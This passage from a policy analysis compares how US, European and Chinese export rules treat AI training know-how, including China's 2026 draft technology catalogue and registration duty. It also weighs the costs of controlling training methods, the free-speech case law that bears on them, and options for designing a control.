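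The research exemption is less like its US counterpart, which depends on publication. The Wassenaar text defines basic scientific research as "experimental or theoretical work undertaken principally to acquire new knowledge" of the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts. The work must also be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Whether research meets this definition depends on how close it is to a practical aim, regardless of whether it is published.

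Suppose a company's theorists study why large neural networks learn general rules instead of memorising their training text. They experiment on tiny networks, prove a few theorems and don't share the results outside the company. If they work in San Francisco, the research is subject to the EAR because the company doesn't intend to publish it. The same research done in Paris could count as basic scientific research, and the theorists could email it to a colleague in Brazil even if the subject were on the EU's control list.

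The company in Paris would have to show that the study wasn't mainly meant to help build better models, though that is probably why it paid for the work. A project plan that promised to cut training costs would weaken its case. The European Commission's 2021 guidance for research organisations suggests using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to a system proven in use. Only work near the bottom of the scale is likely to qualify. Engineers who try the theorists' idea on the company's next commercial model are doing applied work.

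Suppose another company writes an engineering recipe for training a model cheaply and posts it online for anyone to use. The recipe has a practical aim, so it does not count as basic scientific research. But once it is online, it is in the public domain under European rules and published under US rules, so neither system controls it.

US and European rules differ in how they treat research before it is published. An American team that was free to publish from the start may be able to share its drafts under either of the US exclusions. The European definition of "in the public domain" covers only what has already been made available, so a draft doesn't qualify even if the team intends to publish it.

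A Dutch dispute shows that this difference can matter. In 2012, the virologist Ron Fouchier wanted to publish a paper in *Science* on how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government said he needed an export licence to send the manuscript to the journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court sided with the government the following year, but an appeals court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, which left open whether he had needed a licence. Under the EAR, he could have submitted the manuscript without one.

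For now, an AI company in Paris or London will rarely need either exemption for a training method, because neither list appears to have an entry for training ordinary language models. When the EU extended its list in 2025, it added items such as quantum computers and advanced chips.

### China's draft list

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that China's Ministry of Commerce was consulting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about new export controls. Officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of China's most advanced models, according to *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), TechRepublic's summary of the report.

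The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder. In *Announcement No. 48* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

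The ministries would prohibit 14 of the technologies and restrict 26, according to Xie and Huang's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *Ministry of Commerce explains the revision of the export catalogue*. The prohibited technologies include using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, while the restricted ones include using AI to help find software vulnerabilities.

For frontier models, the draft would restrict weights, source code and architecture, as well as the know-how for training and running the models. Rong (2026), in *No getting away: China's "AI ban" shakes the world*, a magazine article, explains that a large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

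- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first figure is the one BIS chose for 4E091, its unenforced entry for closed weights, which left out training methods.

China's draft can control training methods without describing them, because its thresholds apply to the model that a method produces. But a lab may use the same technique on both a small model and a 3-trillion-parameter one, and it isn't obvious that the technique should be restricted when the lab licenses it only for small models. Under the ranking condition, a method could also come off the list because foreign companies had released better models, even though the method hadn't changed.

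Some other conditions concern data and agents. Rong reports that the draft restricts models that a developer trained on China's "important data" and offers as a service, and prohibits exporting those trained on its "core data", a more sensitive category. For agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, one alternative condition is planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps with stated success rates. Another is coordinating 60 or more agents at once.

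A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the list narrow and said that the ministries had consulted the main companies and would remove technologies as they became outdated, according to CCTV News' *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson answers questions on the export catalogue* (2026). That description is fair for the industry as a whole, since few developers train models of this size, but it is less reassuring to those that do.

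### Registration before the list takes effect

The ministries began asking companies for information before the list was final. Since 16 October, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies has had to register with the Ministry of Commerce first. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way on that date.

The announcement lists three situations that require registration: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and putting its owner under foreign control. The ministry can add others by notice. The company has to identify the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal.

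The rule on foreign control is probably partly a response to the case of Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, and the Chinese government blocked the purchase in April 2026. Buying a company gives the buyer its unpublished methods without anyone having to send a file. Rong thinks the case contributed a good deal to the new controls.

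The public comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December, so the AI entries were still a proposal. The registration duty was also still in force, since it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### How China treats open work

The announcement exempts technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. It has no exemption for basic research or for research intended for publication. A secret study of why training works would therefore not be exempt if it counted as part of a listed model's core technology. In Europe, the same study might be exempt because of its subject.

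Rong applies the draft to several leading Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is not, because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but would otherwise be restricted because it ranks in the world's top ten. Rong thinks it is exempt too, because DeepSeek has posted the full weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

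This may be too generous to DeepSeek. If the ministries apply the exemption to each piece of knowledge separately, as BIS does, DeepSeek's weights are exempt but any training method it has kept secret is still restricted. If they apply it to a model as a whole, releasing the weights would exempt the secret methods too. The narrower reading fits the wording better and suits a government that wants to keep valuable know-how at home.

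Caixin's *China restricts or bans export of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar* (2026) reports that models already released are outside the controls, while later open releases can get automatic licences. According to Xie and Huang, the spokesperson said that companies with such licences could export almost as soon as they filed. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources and to work on international standards.

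A Chinese lab would need the state's permission to publish restricted technology, even if permission is a formality, while an American lab would not. The automatic licence presumably doesn't cover prohibited technologies, since a licence can't authorise an export that the law forbids.

Early experience suggests that registration isn't slowing open releases much. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and gone ahead, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax complete open release and overseas licensing* (2026). The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered the open release and overseas licensing of some recent models and some it had yet to release, according to Yicai's *MiniMax completes technology export registration* (2026). These cases are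 weak evidence of how registration would go for a small company, because both companies are well known and the government wanted to hold them up as examples. But the founder of an AI start-up told Cailian Press, in *DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration for taking AI models overseas* (2026), that the process at least gave other companies a model to follow, when previously they had to guess what the rules allowed.

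The draft also doesn't cover selling answers from a restricted model. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The ministry says this doesn't happen when a foreign customer uses a model through an app, a website or a programming interface, but does when a company installs the restricted technology on servers abroad. If those servers belong to the company's own cloud, it can get an automatic licence. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models before registration, so registration did not open the foreign market to the company.

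On this point China's proposal is closer to BIS's old opinions on cloud software than to the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic.

### One entry, three exemptions

The table shows which work would be controlled if all three governments listed the know-how for training models with 10²⁶ or more operations. It is based on the current US and European exclusions and the one in China's draft.

| Work on training such a model | United States | EU and Britain | China |
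|---|---|---|---|
| Secret study of why training works | Controlled | Exempt if it has no primary practical aim | Controlled |
| Secret engineering recipe | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Recipe that the team is free to publish and intends to, still in draft | Exempt if the work is fundamental research | Controlled | Controlled, with an automatic licence for open release |
| Recipe already published | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

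The same entry would also affect different companies in the US than in China. China's best-known developers release the weights of many of their strongest models, so an exemption for public technology frees much of their work from control but not closed models such as ERNIE 5.0. If BIS copied the Chinese entry, it would cover nearly everything that matters commercially to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the US exclusions would exempt little of it because these companies are so secretive.

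A company could take its work out of the controls by publishing it. For example, Baidu could release ERNIE 5.0's weights, and under the draft the government would learn of the release from the licence filing. On the narrower reading of the exemption, Baidu's training method would stay restricted until Baidu published that too.

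## Whether closed training know-how should be controlled

China has proposed a control on the know-how for training large AI models. The Commerce Department could impose one too, by letter or by a new control list entry. For now, the San Francisco company can show its training document to its Indian researcher without a licence. Supporters of a control worry mainly about China's progress or about AI becoming dangerously capable. Opponents think it would hurt American labs more than their rivals.

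### Why methods might be worth controlling

A company's training methods would stay useful to a thief for longer than a copy of one model's weights, which newer models will soon overtake. The thief could use the same methods on the next model and skip the experiments that failed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American labs should protect their algorithmic secrets as well as their weights.

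Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab with two-year-old methods needs eight times as much computing as a lab with the latest ones. The US restricts chip sales to keep Chinese labs short of computing, so a large leak of methods could undo much of the effect of those restrictions.

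The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 14 months. It also measures progress by the whole field, and labs published many of the main advances of that period, including the transformer. A Chinese lab that read every public paper but never saw an American lab's internal documents would therefore be less far behind than the calculation suggests.

Some of the most explicit proposals to restrict research on methods come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pact, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The pact would also restrict research on algorithms,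 because better algorithms would keep making models more capable within those limits. Governments would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

An export control would not achieve this, because American labs could continue improving their algorithms as long as they kept the results from foreigners. The MIRI proposal is evidence that people who think hard about limiting AI regard methods as important, but it doesn't support a rule based on the nationality of the people who learn them.

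*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a system closer to the one for nuclear secrets, in which the government could classify AI research even if a private company had done it. The paper notes that physicists began withholding nuclear results before any government told them to. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding a single number may have delayed the German programme by years, and AI labs have many such numbers. But the physicists acted voluntarily, and the basic science of the bomb was already public.

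Supporters of control also point out that an engineer can remember know-how and use it elsewhere, even if her company stops her from copying files. Only a rule about who learns the method in the first place addresses this problem, and export law already has one. One aim of export controls under the U.S. Code is to prevent unauthorised transfers of technology to foreign persons, including those in the United States.

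### What a control would cost, and whether it would work

The same list of aims includes maintaining American leadership in science, which opponents think a control would damage. Rozenshtein warned in June that a control on weights alone would burden labs' foreign employees. It might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem that prompted it, and in the long run it would make foreign talent hard to recruit. A control on know-how would be worse for these employees, because many researchers can do their jobs without handling the weights, but few could do them without learning how their colleagues train models.

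Supporters can answer that BIS could exempt existing staff, as it did for the 2024 entry on chip manufacturing. Labs would then keep most of their talent, but an exempt researcher could still leave knowing the method, so the exemption gives up much of the appeal of a nationality rule. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how secrets leak. If most leaks come from hackers or from employees a foreign government has recruited, vetting and security would do more good than licences.

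A nationality rule also does not cover Americans. An American engineer can read everything without a licence and then take a job in Beijing. Explaining a listed method to her new employer would be an illegal export, but the US government would have to find out, and by then she would be beyond the reach of US law enforcement.

Rivals may also discover a method for themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, along with a paper on how to train such a model. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had learned from the answers of OpenAI's models. If so, the discovery was less clearly independent, but a control on internal documents would not have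 helped, because DeepSeek would have needed only the public product.

Supporters could reply that a few months matter when the field moves this fast. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a lead that short, a method that stays secret for four months is valuable, but it may be out of date before BIS finishes writing an entry for it.

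*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) accepts that denying a rival a dangerous model could be justifiable, but calls chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". It says the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed after three years of those controls. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The day after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open model and advertised that customers anywhere could download it.

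This shows that foreign customers have alternatives, but it is weaker evidence that chip controls failed. Developers who use OpenRouter may choose a model because it is cheap, and nobody knows how fast Chinese labs would have advanced with unlimited chips.

Direct tests give a better measure of the gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. Asked to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about 20. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest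 closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski call the gap "real but narrowing".

Supporters and opponents of controls can both cite these results. American labs still had an advantage over Kimi K3's developer, but the tests can't show whether it came from know-how, chips or data. If it came mainly from chips, controlling training methods would protect very little.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that parts of the model business are becoming commodities, since open models can nearly match the leaders within a few quarters, and that the US government should abandon export controls that don't work. This is a good argument about the market for models, where most customers can wait a few quarters, but governments worried about cyberattacks may not be willing to wait.

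The law requires some of this weighing. According to the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, the United States is to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy, and only as far as necessary. Commerce must also have a process for judging whether enough of a comparable foreign item is available to make a control ineffective. That judgment is feasible for machine tools, but for a secret training method, Commerce would have to compare one American lab's secrets with those of several Chinese labs.

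### More publication or more secrecy?

Because most controls no longer apply to information once it is published, a rule on closed know-how would burden labs that keep their methods secret but not labs that publish them. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares controls on weights to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". Developers often do the opposite with training methods, releasing a model's weights but not how they trained it. A control on training methods would therefore have more unpublished information to cover, but a company could still end the control by publishing.

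Suppose BIS listed a class of training methods, and the San Francisco company had a team of 40 that included 15 foreign nationals. The company could apply for 15 licences, keep the method from those 15 people, or publish it. Its choice would depend mostly on how long it expected to stay ahead. If rivals would probably find the method within three months, waiting an average of 62 days for licences would use up most of the lead, so the company might as well publish, take the credit and let the whole team work on the method. If it expected the lead to last for years, it would restrict the method to a few Americans while it waited for licences.

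A control would therefore tend to make companies publish short-lived secrets and guard long-lived ones more closely. Supporters might accept that, since the long-lived secrets are the ones they most want to protect. But American researchers would lose the ideas and criticism of colleagues who were excluded from the work. A company with an office in London could also develop methods there and keep them out of the United States, and so perhaps out of the EAR.

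The incentive to publish is probably weak for the most valuable methods. Labs stopped describing their training recipes because of competition, and licensing would have to be very burdensome before they preferred to give those recipes to every rival. Most of the benefit would go to developers that already publish nearly everything. They could hire anyone without a licence and compete for researchers whom secretive labs could no longer assign to all of their work.

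A government that added a method to its export control list would not want companies to publish it, so it would likely demand to see papers before publication. Under the classification system that Mark and Scher consider, researchers would release sensitive findings only after the government had declassified them. The rules for encryption are milder. Some developers who publish source code must email its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency, but they don't have to ask for permission.

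A badly drafted control would harm safety research, which often uses the same methods as the work being controlled. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems from people's judgements about which of two results was better. They hoped it would make AI safer, and it later became central to how companies make chatbots useful. An entry for "technology for training advanced models" would cover the next idea of this kind while it stayed unpublished.

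A control could also make it harder for safety researchers to share their methods with the people who check their work. British and American government testers could examine Kimi K3 together because its weights were going to be public. If they wanted to know how an American lab had trained a closed model to refuse dangerous requests, the lab would need a licence to describe a listed method to the British testers. But the control would also give the lab a new reason to let its safety team publish, since permission granted in advance would keep the team's findings outside the EAR. The lab would still have an incentive to keep secret how it built the model the team studied.

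### Whether talking about secret science is protected speech

The First Amendment limits how far the government can restrict speech, and in the 1990s this became an issue for export controls on computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student in California, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens.

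In 1999, after the Commerce Department had taken over the rules, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend their decisions in court. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. As Mark and Scher stress, the panel's decision is therefore not binding.

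Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to a program that unlocked DVDs, and upheld an order against posting it.

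On this reasoning, a training method has a better claim to protection than a finished model. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and argue about, but not weights, which people don't read. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) takes the same view of weights. Another article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models come close to "pure speech" and that courts should therefore apply their strictest test to rules about them. Under either view, Commerce would find a control on the training document in San Francisco harder to defend under the First Amendment than one on Fable. It could fit the document into export law more easily, though, because the researcher receives the method itself.

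Spoken explanations have a stronger claim to free speech protection than code does. Courts allowed some regulation of code because a computer can run it, whereas a spoken explanation does nothing until a person acts on it. A company could argue that two engineers discussing why a training run failed are no different from two professors discussing their research, and that the government is choosing who may listen. Foreigners who live in the United States generally have free speech rights too.

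The government's best precedents concern weapons. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit heard the case of a company that had sent missile-related know-how to France. It held that the State Department could control technical data, but only if the data was closely related to a listed weapon. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a forbidden use. The court relied on that approach in 2012 when it upheld the conviction of Chi Mak, an engineer who had tried to send naval technology to China.

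The prosecution of John Roth is the case most like a conversation between colleagues. Roth, a professor in Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence, and the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2011. His appeal was about whether the rules covered the data and whether he had broken them wilfully, so it did not settle the free speech question. But the case shows that prosecutors will treat sharing within a research group as a crime.

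An ordinary training method is much further from a weapon than any of this. If a court applied the 1978 decision to the San Francisco document, the government would have trouble showing that the company knew of a forbidden use. It would have a better case for a narrow control, such as one on methods for training a model to break into computer networks.

Mark and Scher think courts may give research in a company less protection than research in a university. That is possible, but the lower standard for "commercial speech" applies mainly to advertising and offers of sale, and engineers discussing a failed training run are doing neither. Mark and Scher also distinguish licensing from classification. Courts accept some licensing systems if decisions are quick and open to challenge. If the government classified AI research and banned its publication, it would have to show a "direct, immediate,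 and irreparable" threat to public safety.

In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although it drew largely on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after another publication had printed similar information. AI methods that several labs are likely to discover at about the same time would be similarly hard to keep secret.

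Current export licensing would do badly under the test for licensing systems, because applicants can wait for months and the 2018 Act rules out the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency. The panel in Bernstein's case found similar faults. Vagle's recommendation to build free speech protections into any licensing system for weights applies more strongly to methods.

### The protection for informational materials

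A company might also rely on a protection that Congress originally wrote for sanctions. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, the President's emergency economic powers don't extend to exports of "any information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. Legion LegalTech relied on this protection when it sued over the loss of Fable.

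The Harvard Law Review essay describes this part of the sanctions law as a limit that the export rules lack. The EAR do lack it, but the statute that authorizes them, the 2018 Act, bars Commerce from using its export control powers on any item that this part of the sanctions law protects. The President can override only the protections for donations such as food and medicine, and must make a formal finding to do so.

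The protection may still not help an AI company. It has an exception for exports that were "otherwise controlled" under two sections of an older export law, one of which covered national security. Congress repealed both sections in 2018 but left the reference to them in place. The company could argue that the exception is now empty, so the protection covers all information. The government would reply that this reading would defeat the 2018 Act, which requires the President to control transfers of technology, because technology consists of information. Courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that defeats the controls it creates.

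A court could avoid the problem by limiting "informational materials" to things like the listed examples, which are mostly made for an audience. A secret training recipe isn't made for an audience, so it would not qualify. Published papers and perhaps published weights would, but the EAR already exclude them. The protection would matter more if BIS tried to control published weights.

The same section protects personal communications that don't involve "a transfer of anything of value". A researcher can therefore tell a friend abroad about her week, but if she explains a method that saves $100 million a year, she has probably transferred something of value.

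### Four ways to design a control

The government could write a narrow control list entry, exempt vetted employees from it, set security standards that apply regardless of nationality, or keep sending letters. The table shows how each option would affect the researcher in San Francisco.

| Design | Could she read the document? | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow list entry | Only with a licence or exception, if the entry covers India | Same public rule for every lab | Hard to describe a secret method |
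| Exemption for vetted staff | Yes, once vetted | Keeps most of the talent | Depends on fair and fast vetting |
| Security standards | Yes, if her job requires it | Covers Americans and hackers too | Can't stop people from remembering |
| Letters | Not without a licence, if the letter covers all foreign staff | Fast and confidential | No published criteria |

A list entry is the most orderly option. Companies could comment on a draft, and the exclusions for published information and fundamental research would limit its scope. But describing a secret method in the Federal Register would show rivals what to look for, unless the description was so vague that companies couldn't tell what was controlled.

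BIS would also have to decide what makes a method dangerous enough to list. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests for controlling models that also work for methods. Under an incremental-risk test, the government restricts only what would give an adversary something it can't get elsewhere. Under a capability-based test, it restricts anything that provides a sensitive ability, even if others already have it. The incremental-risk test would produce few controls, but officials would need to know what foreign labs can do. The capability-based test is easier to apply, and could cover nearly every leading lab. Hoefer expects agencies to be drawn to it for its convenience, but also sees a serious argument for it, because nobody can take back a capability that has spread.

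Commerce could pair a control list entry with an exemption for vetted staff, since the 2018 Act allows it to create exceptions. It tried something similar for organisations when it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a list of what Mayer Brown calls "specific trusted partners". Lutnick could change that list at will. An exemption that employees could rely on would need published conditions, a deadline for vetting and a way to correct mistakes.

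Security standards would apply to an American engineer as well as to her Indian colleague. A company might have to log who opens its most valuable documents, keep them off the general network, and limit access to each project to the people who work on it. Training know-how would be harder to protect than weights. A weights file is huge, so a company can notice someone copying it or slow the transfer down, but a training recipe may fit on one page. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to secure algorithmic secrets, and how the government could help, among its open research questions.

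The legal basis is also uncertain, because export law regulates transfers, not how a company stores its own files. Congress could pass a security law. Without one, BIS could list the methods and exempt companies that meet the standard. The researcher could then keep working without her own licence, and the company would have a strong reason to improve its security. Listing the methods with this exemption seems better than listing them alone, if BIS can describe the methods at all.

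Letters avoid that difficulty because BIS can privately tell one company exactly which document it means. The R Street Institute criticises the Anthropic letter for having no published criteria and for singling out a company that the administration was already fighting, when another company's model reportedly had the same weakness. It also argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Roth's conviction shows that this claim is too strong, but a letter about a conversation would certainly be harder to enforce than one about a shipment of chips.

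Just Security suggests that Commerce may have to rely on one-off letters unless the government will consider broader AI safety rules. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can become a rule that nobody debated. A letter would be easier to defend if it gave reasons, expired after perhaps 60 days and let the company challenge it before a judge. None of the three letters to Anthropic had an expiry date, and the last left Lutnick free to start again.
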